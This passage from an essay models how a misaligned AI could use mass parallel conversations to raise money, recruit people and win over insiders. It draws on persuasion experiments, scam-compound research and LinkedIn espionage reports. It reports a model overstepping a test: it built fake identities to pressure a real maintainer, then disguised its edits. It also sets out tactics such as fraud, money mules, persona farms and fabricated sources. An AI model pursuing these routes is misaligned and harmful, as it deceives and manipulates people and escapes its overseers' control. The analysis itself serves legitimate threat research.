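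The first report is more than two years old, and models have become much more persuasive since. OpenAI can also report only the operations it catches, which may be the clumsier ones. The Breakout Scale is a poor measure of operations that don't need a large audience. If an AI sent private messages to thousands of people and one of them agreed to help it, the operation would have succeeded, but it would get a very low score because it reached almost no audience.

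Simon comes to a similar conclusion from the research on persuasion. He accepts that AI can persuade and that it has become extremely cheap, but he expects several bottlenecks, including getting attention and changing views people already hold, to limit its influence for the foreseeable future. He also distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. His doubts about persuasion may not fully apply to a misaligned AI, which could get a reply by pretending to be a recruiter with a job offer or an old classmate. The political chatbots mostly had to say who had sent them, and they offered something few people wanted. The texting campaigns' figures can't be used to estimate how much a good lie would raise the response rate.

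### When one reply is enough

Tadepalli and Simon are mostly concerned with public opinion, where the average matters. The average matters less to an AI looking for a helper. At a 1 percent response rate, a million texts still start 10,000 conversations, and if 10 to 20 percent of those people stay for ten or more texts, the AI has 1,000 to 2,000 people willing to talk at some length.

If one respondent in 1,000 would agree to help, the AI would need about 5,000 conversations to be almost certain of finding someone. At a 1% reply rate, it would have to text 500,000 people, which would cost $5,000 at a cent per text. The low reply rate makes the search a hundred times larger than it would be if everyone replied, but the search is still possible as long as any willing person will do and nobody stops the texts first.

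The low response rate is a much bigger problem when the AI needs a reply from specific people. If only five people can unlock a particular server and each has a 1 percent chance of replying to a stranger, the chance that at least one replies is about 5 percent, however many other people the AI texts. The AI could try again under new personas, and 100 separate approaches, each with an independent 1 percent chance, would raise the chance of at least one reply to 63 percent. But each of the five would then have heard from 20 strangers, and if they work in the same office, they might mention it to one another.

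## Raising money

Fundraising suits parallel conversations better than other tasks do. An AI that needs one particular server unlocked may depend on five people, but one that needs £10,000 to rent its own server can get the money from almost anyone. Most adults have some money to give, and 2,000 gifts of £5 are worth as much as one of £10,000. Each gift also helps even if other people refuse, whereas a plan that needs both a guard and a technician fails if either refuses. A refusal does the AI little harm, because it can ask someone else.

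### Claude against professional fundraisers

In the last of their four experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, the fundraising firm they had also used for the attitude experiments. The firm had raised money for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. Each of the 2,888 participants had a text conversation with Claude, with a canvasser, or, in the control group, with an AI that made no appeal. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The appeals lasted a median of ten minutes.

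Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The share of participants who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers, and Claude's donors gave 12.9 pence more on average than the canvassers' donors. These two differences can account for the gap in the overall average only if at least about two-thirds of the people who talked to a canvasser gave something. Few fundraisers could expect so many strangers to give, so the experiment must have made giving unusually easy.

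Earlier research had found that conversations packed with information work well for changing opinions but less well for getting people to take political action. The researchers therefore told Claude to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. Participants rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques the researchers asked about, but people who feel convinced may rate everything highly. The researchers also let Claude write at full speed. In the attitude experiments, slowing the AI had erased its lead over debaters, and nobody knows how much of its fundraising lead would remain if it were slowed too.

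About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and asked again how much they wanted to donate. Neither Claude's appeals nor the canvassers' had a detectable effect on this new decision. This would matter less to a misaligned AI that needs a single payment than to a charity that relies on repeat donations, but the AI would probably have to make a new appeal each time it wanted more money.

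### From a £1 bonus to real money

Claude's appeal added 21.3 pence to the gift per conversation, so 10,000 conversations would bring in about £2,130. Ten minutes of a participant's time cost £2, more than nine times as much as the appeal added. An AI that looked for donors by text message would also lose money at this rate, because it would spend about a dollar on texts to start each conversation.

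However, nobody in the experiment could give more than £1. AppcoUK's real campaigns for Save the Children raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 per donor. The total an AI could raise is

money raised = conversations × share who give × average gift

With 10,000 conversations and an average gift of £36.50, this gives:

| Share who give | Donors | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | £365 |
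| 0.58% | 58 | about £2,130 |
| 2% | 200 | £7,300 |
| 10% | 1,000 | £36,500 |

The AI would match the £2,130 if only one person in 170 gave, and raise 17 times as much if one in ten did. The experiment can't show which rate is more realistic, because no one in it was asked to give their own money. AppcoUK's totals don't show this either, because they leave out everyone who refused.

The share would probably be far lower than in the experiment. Participants were giving away a bonus they had just received, to a charity with a familiar name, while being paid to listen. Someone who gives £36.50 to an unfamiliar cause has to take it out of their wages. If each conversation costs a dollar in texts and the average gift is $50, one respondent in 50 has to give for the AI to break even.

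The average also doesn't show large gifts. The $50,000 that Marc Andreessen sent to Truth_Terminal equals a thousand gifts of $50. An AI that talks to many people might therefore raise more from finding one rich sympathizer than from all the small donations.

### Romance scams and their workers

A misaligned AI could also raise money by fraud. Online scams are useful evidence because they depend on long, tailored conversations under false personas, and gangs already run them on a huge scale. According to *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), UN investigators estimate that gangs have forced hundreds of thousands of trafficked people to run online scams. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports that such workers manage dozens of conversations at once. If 200,000 workers each keep two dozen going, they hold almost five million conversations at the same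 time.

These workers belong to many separate gangs, so no single group controls all five million. Still, the shortage of human hours in premise 2 is partly a shortage of people willing to do this work for an affordable wage. Gangs that enslave their workers have largely avoided the second shortage.

Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people, most of them trafficking survivors, who had worked in or with scam compounds in Southeast Asia. In the romance-baiting scams they studied, a worker contacts a stranger, perhaps by pretending to have texted a wrong number, and spends weeks or months building a friendship or romance. A senior colleague then takes over and persuades the victim to invest in a fake cryptocurrency platform.

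In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff worked on the first two stages. They followed scripts, often copying and pasting from them, and dropped people who seemed poor or skeptical. The other 13 percent managed the division, took the victims' money, laundered it and ran the technology.

The researchers built an agent from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o to test whether an AI could do the routine part. The agent made typos, waited before answering, kept daily summaries and sent a message if the other person went quiet. For a week, 22 volunteers chatted on WhatsApp with both the agent and a human partner, believing both were human. The human partners had six hours of training in scammers' methods.

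Volunteers trusted the AI more and sent it most of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. Ten of the 22 volunteers (46 percent) installed the AI's app, and four (18 percent) installed the human's. A gap of six people is weak evidence, especially since the AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app. The human partners were also university staff, without the months of practice that real scammers have. But the result suggests that even models that are now old can keep up a friendship for a week under a human persona.

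It provides less evidence about getting money. Installing a free app is much easier than handing over savings, and the insiders said that gangs leave the last stage to their most skilled people because one mistake can waste weeks of work. If an AI handled the first two stages and brought in ten times as many victims, these skilled people would become the bottleneck. A misaligned AI would have to do their work itself or find people to do it.

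### How far criminals have automated

All 34 insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onward said they used ChatGPT daily, mostly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described an AI that ran a whole scam, and they named cost as the main obstacle, since forced labor was still cheaper than AI.

This is surprising, given how little conversation costs. At GPT-6 Luna's current rates, rereading a 60-turn conversation costs about 9 cents, though months of daily chat would cost more. But the insiders were talking about older models, and a gang that already has guards, dormitories and captive workers saves little by replacing one worker. A misaligned AI has no such workforce, so it would have more reason to automate.

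Small-time criminals have also struggled. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime forums, found people trying to use AI to chat with more victims or clients at once. It quotes one comment that "everyone is trying to do this and most are failing". The difficulties forum users discuss include getting fake accounts past identity checks, which better conversation doesn't solve.

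The best official figures come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The center received 22,364 complaints mentioning AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million, about 4 percent of the $20.9 billion total. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses. The report notes that AI lets scammers quickly generate thousands of conversations that look different to each target.

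These figures are a poor measure of how much AI adds. They include scams that used cloned voices and fake celebrity videos, and they don't show how much the criminals would have stolen without AI. They also leave out cases where the victim never noticed the AI. Only 2 percent of losses to romance scams had a reported link to AI, which is hard to reconcile with what the insiders said about using ChatGPT every day.

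According to the same report, investment fraud of all kinds cost victims $8.65 billion, over a thousand times the $7.9 million lost to charity fraud. The true gap is probably smaller, because people who give to a fake charity may never find out. Even so, an AI willing to lie would have good reason to promise a profit instead of asking for a donation.

### Getting paid

If a thousand people pay into one bank account, a single complaint can block all of their money, even if the conversations that persuaded them were independent.

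The FBI describes such a case. In March 2025, a property buyer in Missouri received an email that seemed to come from the title company, with instructions to wire more than $1.3 million. After the victim complained, the FBI had the account frozen and learned that other victims had also paid into it. When a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account, the receiving bank questioned the transfer because of the earlier freeze, and the city's bank recalled it.

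In 2025, the FBI tried to stop payments in 3,900 cases and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake. That is a high success rate, but the frozen money was only about 3 percent of all reported losses. An AI that spread the payments it received over many accounts and moved the money quickly could keep much of it. But donors who pay by card can dispute the payment weeks later, so the AI couldn't count on keeping all of it.

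Opening many accounts requires many identities. Criminals often use "mules", people who receive stolen money and pass it on. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) explains that many mules don't know they are moving stolen money, because scammers recruit them through job offers or romance. The owner of the account in the Missouri case was himself the victim of another scam and had instructions to send $1 million to Hong Kong. An AI could look for many mules at once, but each one might keep the money, forget to send it or talk to the bank.

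Cryptocurrency avoids some of these problems. An AI can create a wallet without a passport, and no bank can recall a payment. More than half of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025 involved cryptocurrency, which shows that ordinary people can learn to pay with it. But many donors would find it inconvenient or suspicious, and the AI would still need someone who accepts it as payment for servers or labor.

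Separate personas cost money too. According to Gressel and colleagues, scammers often buy identity documents for $70 to $100 to set up a social media profile. At that price, using a different profile for each of 10,000 conversations would cost $700,000 to $1 million. An AI that raised only a few thousand pounds from those conversations would have to use each profile with hundreds of people, or forge the documents.

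Some of the people an AI asks for money may be AI decoys. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* describes decoys that pose as victims or accomplices to gather information about scammers. Scammers, in turn, use AI to screen out the decoys. Talking to a decoy costs an AI little money, but the decoy could learn where the AI wants payments sent.

An honest appeal would avoid some of these dangers, but donors would have to trust whoever received the money. Save the Children spent decades earning that trust, and an AI with a new cause would have to use a known charity's name or build its own reputation. It would also have competitors, because if Claude can raise three times as much as a canvasser, charities have good reason to use it themselves. A donor who hears from twenty excellent fundraisers in a week won't give twenty times as much, and the effect Hackenburg and colleagues measured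 came from one appeal for one charity.

### Would it need donations?

Claude raised 21.3 pence per ten-minute conversation, or about £1.28 an hour. An AI that can write software or translate contracts could probably earn more by doing that work. Customers would also be paying for something useful, so they would have less reason to complain or ask for their money back.

But the AI would have to compete with other copies of the same model. A company that wants a program written can rent a model directly from its developer and has little reason to pay extra to an anonymous one. The AI could charge much more by posing as a human freelancer.

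The FBI reports that North Korea has sent thousands of workers around the world to get remote IT jobs under false pretenses and earn money for its weapons program. An AI could apply for many remote jobs at once, but it would need identities that satisfy employers and accounts that can receive wages, much as it would for donations.

Donations would be most useful to an AI that can't yet get regular work, or that needs more money than its work brings in. But a job can also provide access to a company's network, which a donor usually can't. Some of the North Korean workers used that access to steal sensitive data.

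## Recruiting people who will act

Suppose Mike, the invented retired driver, has persuaded Joan that the town needs a bypass. She may do nothing further. She may sign the petition, which takes a minute. She may accept $25 to photograph the traffic at a junction without knowing who wants the pictures. Or she may spend her evenings for a year running the local campaign and making decisions when Mike isn't around to ask.

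Each of these demands more of the AI than the last. It can win her agreement with a good conversation and get her signature by adding a link. To get the photographs, it has to pay her and check that she went. To get a year of evenings, it has to keep her committed through bad weather, arguments with other volunteers and her husband's doubts. Extra copies of the AI can hold more conversations, but they don't provide more money for wages or more people like Joan with a year to spare.

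### Getting people to sign

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Participants talked for about seven minutes with a model such as GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to get them to sign a real petition without revealing that goal. Petition topics included nuclear weapons, the voting system and the treatment of pigs. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive emails. A control group talked with an AI about something neutral, such as recycling.

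The persuasive conversations raised the share of participants who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, participants also gave 8 pence more of their bonus to the organization behind the petition. They could raise further money for it by clicking on the screen up to 100 times, a task designed to be tedious. The conversations added only 2.3 clicks, and that effect depended partly on a single petition, about child poverty.

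The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The instruction to supply facts about the issue, which had done so well in *Levers*, was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of the eight at getting signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points. Having people plan when and how they would act gained 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the techniques gained 23.7. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite this research as a reason to test AI's effects on donations as well as attitudes.

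But eight strategies are too few to rule out a connection, because a correlation of 0.18 is then compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The comparison is also between sets of instructions rather than people, so someone who changes her mind could still be more likely to sign.

Which people responded may matter more. Opinions shifted mostly among participants who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who did. An AI looking for helpers might therefore do better to find and ask people who already share its goal than to convert its opponents. Holding many conversations at once suits that kind of search. If a million texts led to 10,000 conversations, and respondents behaved like these participants, the AI would gain about 2,000 signatures. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues suspect that getting people to talk is a bigger obstacle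 than choosing the right technique, since all eight strategies worked.

### Google DeepMind's tests of manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented health supplements. Some read cards that favored one option, while others talked with the model, which had a hidden goal. In one version, the model's instructions forbade deception. In another, they told it to use manipulative techniques such as false promises and appeals to fear or guilt.

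Afterwards, participants could act on their choice with what they believed was real money. They could donate part of a bonus to a nonprofit that supported their view of the policy, stake a bonus on their investments, or give up part of a bonus for a trial of the supplement. The table compares the cards with the model that had instructions to manipulate. "Changed sides" is the share of people who started against the favored option and ended up for it.

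| Subject | Changed sides, AI | Changed sides, cards | Committed money, AI | Committed money, cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% | 31% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance | 65% | 35% | 62% | 52% |
| Health | 55% | 46% | 11% | 10% |

The AI's lead was smaller for money than for beliefs on all three subjects, and for policy and health the difference in money could be due to chance. About 40 percent of participants agreed to sign a petition for the AI's side of the policy, compared with 34 percent of those who read the cards. Because the petition always matched the participant's final opinion, some of this gain may come from more people ending up on the AI's side. The gain is smaller than in the British experiments partly because the cards were themselves persuasive, while the comparison in those experiments, a chat about recycling, was not.

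Manipulative techniques didn't clearly help. In the policy conversations, the model used them in 30 percent of its replies when it was instructed to manipulate and in 9 percent when it was given only the goal, but the two versions got almost the same number of signatures. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less success, though the model may have used them when a conversation was already going badly.

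Participants in India were more willing than those in other countries to commit themselves and their money on policy and health, even though their existing beliefs grew stronger less often. This pattern includes the people who only read cards, so it may reflect how people respond to such offers in general more than the effect of AI.

### Hiring people for errands

An AI that can pay people to act doesn't have to persuade them. RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people for physical tasks, opened in February 2026. According to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026), the site reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks. In December, its homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, advertised more than 787,000 profiles.

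The site has had far less work to offer. Mehta and Deshkumar examined 303 listings from its first month and found that almost none of the advertised places had been filled. A third of the listings were posted through channels meant for software, some of them seconds apart, but people can use those channels too. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) counted 779 tasks at the end of May, only 72 of which were labeled as having an agent or bot as the employer. One rival site had a single listing and another had none.

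The founder, Alexander Liteplo, told El País that humans who run or use agents post most of the listings (Pérez Colomé, 2026, *Hire a human*). In October, an artist named Peter Weiler hired someone to stand in a square in Budapest for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job". The Wired reporter Reece Rogers offered his services for $5 an hour and earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*.

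There is little evidence that AIs are hiring people on their own initiative, but better evidence that people will do odd jobs without asking why. One listing offered €9 to walk slowly in circles outside Porto City Hall for ten minutes and record a video. It gave no reason, and Pérez Colomé reports that someone did it. Workers also had no reliable way to find out who was paying. Mehta and Deshkumar found that the site's data described the employer as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including every one that had come through a software channel. It is also legally unclear who would answer a worker's complaint. An AI agent has no legal identity, and JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) calls it an open question whether the worker's contract is with the agent's developer, the account owner or the platform.

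Holding many conversations at once adds little to recruiting. The typical listing in the February data drew 29 applications, so a single advertisement can attract enough applicants, and a human employer can post one just as easily. The AI also has to pay the same wages as anyone else. At the median price of $25, 10,000 tasks would cost $250,000, while a short chat with each worker would cost $25 in total, at the quarter of a cent per chat calculated earlier.

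The AI then has to find out whether the work was done. Workers were asked for a photo in 37 percent of the listings YeckehZaare studied, proof of identity in 31 percent, and work or evidence on several separate occasions in 19 percent. A photo may be old or fake. The AI could pay a second person to check on the first, but this would roughly double the wages. It would work for a poster on a street corner, but less well for a job that takes an expert to judge, such as setting up a server.

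### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Some people have acted for an AI's benefit without pay. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and many described the old model as a companion or a substitute for a therapist. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users, but early in 2026 it announced that developers would lose access to the model in February.

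*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyzed a sample of 1,482 posts from the campaign. About 27 percent expressed an emotional attachment to the model, and 13 percent expressed a practical dependence on it, such as a work routine built around it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts by theme and found that 11 percent were mainly about collective action.

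The attachment, the campaign and OpenAI's partial reversal are well documented, but there is no evidence that GPT-4o intended any of them. Its copies talked to their users separately, and the users organized the campaign themselves. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional rapport can lead people to oppose its removal. That could happen without the model planning it, because people defend things they love.

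This is probably the closest real case to an AI winning supporters through a vast number of private conversations. But posting under a hashtag is easy, and the users were trying to keep something they themselves wanted, so their campaign doesn't show that they would have done work that benefited only the AI.

Adele Lopez made a stronger claim in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* in September 2025, after looking through hundreds and perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts. Many belonged to people who, like their chatbot's persona, were fascinated by spirals. Lopez concluded that such personas were "convincing their users to do things" that promoted certain interests, including creating more personas of the same kind. Lopez thought that most of the cases looked parasitic, many were fairly harmless and few involved psychosis.

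CivAI's *Parasitic AI* reports that the persona began to direct a project in about 30 percent of cases. Some users spread texts meant to produce the same persona in other chatbots, or tried to move theirs from GPT-4o to Claude. Others copied messages between two AIs by hand, and one user joked that people were "copy and paste bots".

The posts are real, but "parasitic" is an interpretation. A commenter on *the rise of parasitic ai* suggested that the users may believe they are giving humanitarian aid to sentient beings, which would make their actions misguided altruism. *Persona Parasitology*, a later post, notes that the talk of parasites has so far been mostly descriptive and asks what the idea would predict. The personas needn't have intended anything, either. Chain letters have no intentions, but the ones that get people to copy them survive. Because Lopez looked for striking accounts,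 the 30 percent figure doesn't show how common such projects are among ordinary users.

### Keeping and managing recruits

An AI that intended to recruit people would have to keep them. If a tenth of its recruits lost interest each month, only 28 percent would be left after a year, so it would need to start with about 350 to finish with 100. Since persuasive effects fade, the AI would have to keep giving recruits reasons to stay.

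Human movements struggle with this because organizers run out of time, but an AI wouldn't. A human group would need about 63 people working full time to give 1,000 recruits half an hour of attention every day. An AI could have a 60-turn chat with each of them for about $90 a day in total, at the price calculated earlier for GPT-6 Luna. It could also remember what each person was worried about last week. Being able to keep up this contact is the best reason to think that parallelism still matters after the first conversation, and users' attachment to GPT-4o suggests that some people would welcome the contact.

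Others wouldn't act. An agent called Adi offered Rogers $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic's office on behalf of a startup. The Decoder reports that when he hesitated, the agent sent him ten messages in 24 hours and then emailed him. He wrote that the messages gave him "the ick". A human manager with forty other people to chase might have left him alone, which might have made him more likely to deliver the flowers.

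The AI would also depend on its recruits to tell it what was happening. A foreman can see that nobody has unloaded the van, but an AI texting the driver may be told that everything is fine. Talking to more people won't reveal the delay if they are embarrassed to admit it. The AI will also give the wrong instructions to anyone waiting for the van.

Recruits may also find each other, as the #keep4o users did without anyone organizing them. If Joan asks online whether a retired driver has asked anyone else for photographs of a junction, two or three replies could reveal the pattern. YeckehZaare notes that online workers already have tools for exposing how employers behave and for acting together. An AI could avoid this problem by disclosing that it is an AI, but then it could recruit only people willing to work for one.

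If each recruit has a 1 percent chance per month of mentioning the work in public, a group of five has a 55 percent chance of staying quiet for a year, but a group of 100 has only a 37 percent chance of staying quiet for one month. An AI that wants secrecy therefore has a strong reason to keep its group small.

### Whether a few people would be enough

An AI might need to recruit only a small group. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that the threshold for persuasion is low because existing AIs can already get some people to act against their own interests, such as people with "AI psychosis" who have wrecked their lives for a chatbot's persona. The post acknowledges that religions find it hard to convert adults, but argues that it would be easier for a god that actually answers prayers.

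The post describes human proxies taking over countries, but a commenter imagines something more modest. Five people of slightly above-average ability, with different skills, could trust one another through an AI they all talked to. Few people, for example, have both the technical skill to work out how a social network promotes posts and the social skill to exploit that knowledge. The AI would introduce someone with one skill to someone with the other and help them get along, and they might do most of the planning themselves. It wouldn't have to manage thousands of recruits or be more persuasive than a likeable friend.

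The same commenter says that engineers and security experts would be the most useful recruits, but that the people the commenter has seen fall in love with GPT-4o or Claude are mostly from other groups. This is one person's impression, but requiring particular skills would make recruits harder to find. For example, if one person in 2,000 would become devoted to the AI, and one in 20 of those had the right skills, the AI would need about 200,000 conversations to find five such people. At a 1 percent response rate, that would take 20 million texts to strangers, though a popular assistant could search among its own users instead.

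Other critics doubt that words alone can produce such devotion. One commenter points out that Charles Manson controlled his followers with drugs and power games as well as arguments. Another expects superhuman persuasion to arrive long after superhuman mathematics, because human persuasion has been evolving for so long. But an AI wouldn't need superhuman persuasion if it only had to find five people already inclined to help.

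Another commenter asks what an AI would do with power if it still needed humans to run the economy. Someone replies that it would convince everyone that AI is safe, speed up the production of robots, and take over once the robots could do the work. Five loyal friends could help the AI start on this plan, but they couldn't build the robots, so it would also have to persuade governments, companies and engineers, many of whom would be getting advice from other AIs.

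## Cultivating insiders and the risk of being reported

Suppose Joan's brother, Colin, manages a data center, and the AI behind Mike wants him to keep a server running that his company has told him to shut down. Colin is an insider, meaning he has authorized access that the AI lacks, and he is a much harder target than a donor. Only four other people could do what he can, so the AI can't easily replace him if he refuses. His employer has warned him about friendly strangers who ask about his work. He could lose his job or go to prison for helping, so he would have to trust whoever was asking, and building that trust takes months. If he reports the conversation to the security office in the fifth month, the AI loses five months of work and the other four people hear about it that afternoon. If the company requires two people to approve the change, the AI has to win over both without either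 of them reporting it.

### From finding a person to trusting them

Intelligence services have long experience with this problem and usually describe recruitment in five stages. An officer spots a person with useful access, assesses whether that person might help and why, develops a relationship over months or years, asks for help, and then manages the new source.

An AI could do much of this. Spotting is mostly reading, since many people publish their job history, and assessing and developing are largely conversation. If each relationship takes two hours a week, a full-time officer can maintain at most 20, while an AI could maintain one with every data center manager in the country.

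But neither side can tell from conversation alone whether the other is honest. The officer needs to know that the source isn't reporting their meetings to his employer, and the source needs to know that the officer will keep his name secret. Services therefore also meet sources in person, check what they provide against other information, and can offer protection that only a government can give. An AI could do the checking, but it would need human helpers to meet Colin, and he might reasonably doubt that an anonymous friend could help him if the police came.

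### Outreach is already a mass activity

Foreign intelligence services already contact possible insiders in bulk on professional networking sites such as LinkedIn. When the UK government announced an app for checking such contacts, Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, said the agency had seen over 10,000 disguised approaches. TechRadar's *MI5 claims Chinese spies are using LinkedIn to steal Western secrets* gives a later figure of over 20,000 people contacted. Because the earlier figure counts approaches rather than people, the two don't show exactly how fast the activity grew.

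In November 2025, the speaker of the House of Commons passed on an MI5 warning that Chinese nationals were using LinkedIn profiles to "conduct outreach at scale" for China's Ministry of State Security, according to the Associated Press (2025). Information Age's *Chinese spies use LinkedIn to target Australian officials* (2026) lists politicians, police and public servants among the targets in Australia. South China Morning Post's *US and ‘Five Eyes’ allies warn of LinkedIn China spying threat* (2026) reports that the FBI, MI5 and other agencies in the Five Eyes alliance issued a joint warning in June 2026 about recruitment through sites like LinkedIn. AEI's *China’s LinkedIn Espionage Is Only Getting More Advanced* (2026) calls the warning unprecedented.

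Finding targets takes little effort. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) reports that on one networking site, more than 35,000 Australians have profiles indicating access to sensitive and possibly classified information. About 7,000 of them mention defense work, and 400 say they work on AUKUS, Australia's submarine and technology pact with Britain and the United States. An AI could write to all 400 within a minute, but the group is small enough that a clerk could do it in a week.

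The later stages still seem to take individual attention, and even a service that can send thousands of first messages uses people to build the relationships. The speaker said the British approaches aimed to collect information and lay "the groundwork for long-term relationships", with the help of recruitment agents and consultants. Security minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament that Chinese officers often hid behind cover companies or outside headhunters. According to The Nightly's *UK spy agency MI5 warns MPs over Chinese recruitment ‘headhunters’ using LinkedIn*, MI5 believed the two profiles it named belonged to real headhunters.

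An AI might replace some of those headhunters, which would be a real gain for it. The size of the gain is hard to estimate, because the published figures count approaches and don't show how many people replied or gave anything away. The agencies that publish these figures also want people to be careful, and they can't count approaches that nobody noticed.

Defenders can also reach many people at once, and one warning covers every fake profile. Britain's "Think Before You Link" campaign teaches public servants to be wary of such contacts, a lesson they can still use when AI makes first messages easier to send. The Government Security Profession's *Think Before You Link to the Civil Service and beyond* (2021) reports that a short run of LinkedIn ads got over 85,000 views for a relatively small investment.

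### Many voices around one person

The AI could also use its parallel conversations to give Colin a dozen new friends, instead of giving a thousand people one each.

Suppose Colin thinks that anyone he talks to online has a 20 percent chance of being wrong or dishonest. If three people independently tell him the same thing, the chance that all three are wrong or dishonest is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. If one AI is behind all three, the chance is still 20 percent. Colin would be reasoning sensibly from the false assumption that the three were independent, so intelligence wouldn't protect him much. He would have to find out that they were connected.

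People have used this approach without AI. For years, a volunteer named Lasse Collin was almost the only maintainer of XZ Utils, a set of free data-compression tools included in most versions of the Linux operating system. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. In 2022, several other accounts with little history elsewhere complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed him to bring in another maintainer. Collin answered that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby. He gradually gave Jia Tan more authority, and in February 2024 Jia Tan released a version containing a hidden backdoor that could have let its makers run commands on many servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it the following month after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than they should.

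Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan or proved that the same people ran the complaining accounts, though many security researchers suspect they did. The work started about a year before ChatGPT came out, so it was almost certainly done by people rather than an AI. If the accounts belonged together, only one had to earn Collin's trust, which it did by being useful for a long time, while the others just had to make him feel that he was letting people down.

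The operation took more than two years and targeted one project. A human group could perhaps run a few like it at once. An AI could attempt thousands, and since current models write good code, it could also do the useful work. It would still have to wait for each maintainer to come to rely on it. And Freund found the backdoor by examining how the software behaved, so even perfect personas would not have prevented the discovery.

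In July 2026, an AI tried something similar without being told to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models on a hacking exercise that required retrieving protected data from a simulated network. It had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went outside the exercise and submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), Mythos 5 researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

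All of AISI's recorded cases took place within about three days. Mythos 5 could quickly invent supporters, but not a two-year record of useful contributions. The maintainer may also have been on guard, since the XZ Utils attack is well known among maintainers. AISI still warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

The incident also suggests how copies of an AI might work together. One agent left public messages on GitHub, the site where the project's code is stored, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise. It explained how to reuse the accounts it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. The agents had no shared memory, so they coordinated through notes that anyone could read, including AISI's investigators.

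Mythos 5 may have misunderstood what it was doing, since it called its targets "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the attack with a simulated internet. They restarted the model from a summary of its earlier work and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. With about four pieces of evidence added, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked separately, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. It still attacked in every replay with 16 pieces added. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Six of the seven models tested this way often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people.

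So a misunderstanding can't be the whole explanation. But Mythos 5 was pursuing the goal AISI had given it, and chose only the means itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in a minority of its runs (9 of 43). The incident is good evidence that a current model may surround a real person with invented people when that seems useful for a task. It is much weaker evidence that this works, because the one maintainer under pressure said no.

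A single copy of a model can play all of these identities, so surrounding one person doesn't require much parallelism. Parallelism matters if the AI is surrounding thousands of people at once, or if the identities around a person are real people who each get their information from a different copy.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* illustrates the second possibility with a story in which an AI wants a politician to believe that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining her. The AI tells her this directly. Her chief of staff, who uses the same AI, mentions that the adviser has been away a lot. The AI also fabricates a think tank report criticizing the adviser's foreign policy advice. She gets angry emails from voters, some real and some synthetic. When she asks the AI for evidence on the other side, it gives her the weakest it can find.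 She sees half a dozen sources that agree, but all of them trace back to one AI.

This AI would have advantages over Mike. It doesn't need a false name, and it has earned her trust by being right. For instance, when she ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, the bill cost her state $40 million. She also has no suspicious stranger to report. The chief of staff isn't lying and doesn't know he is part of anything.

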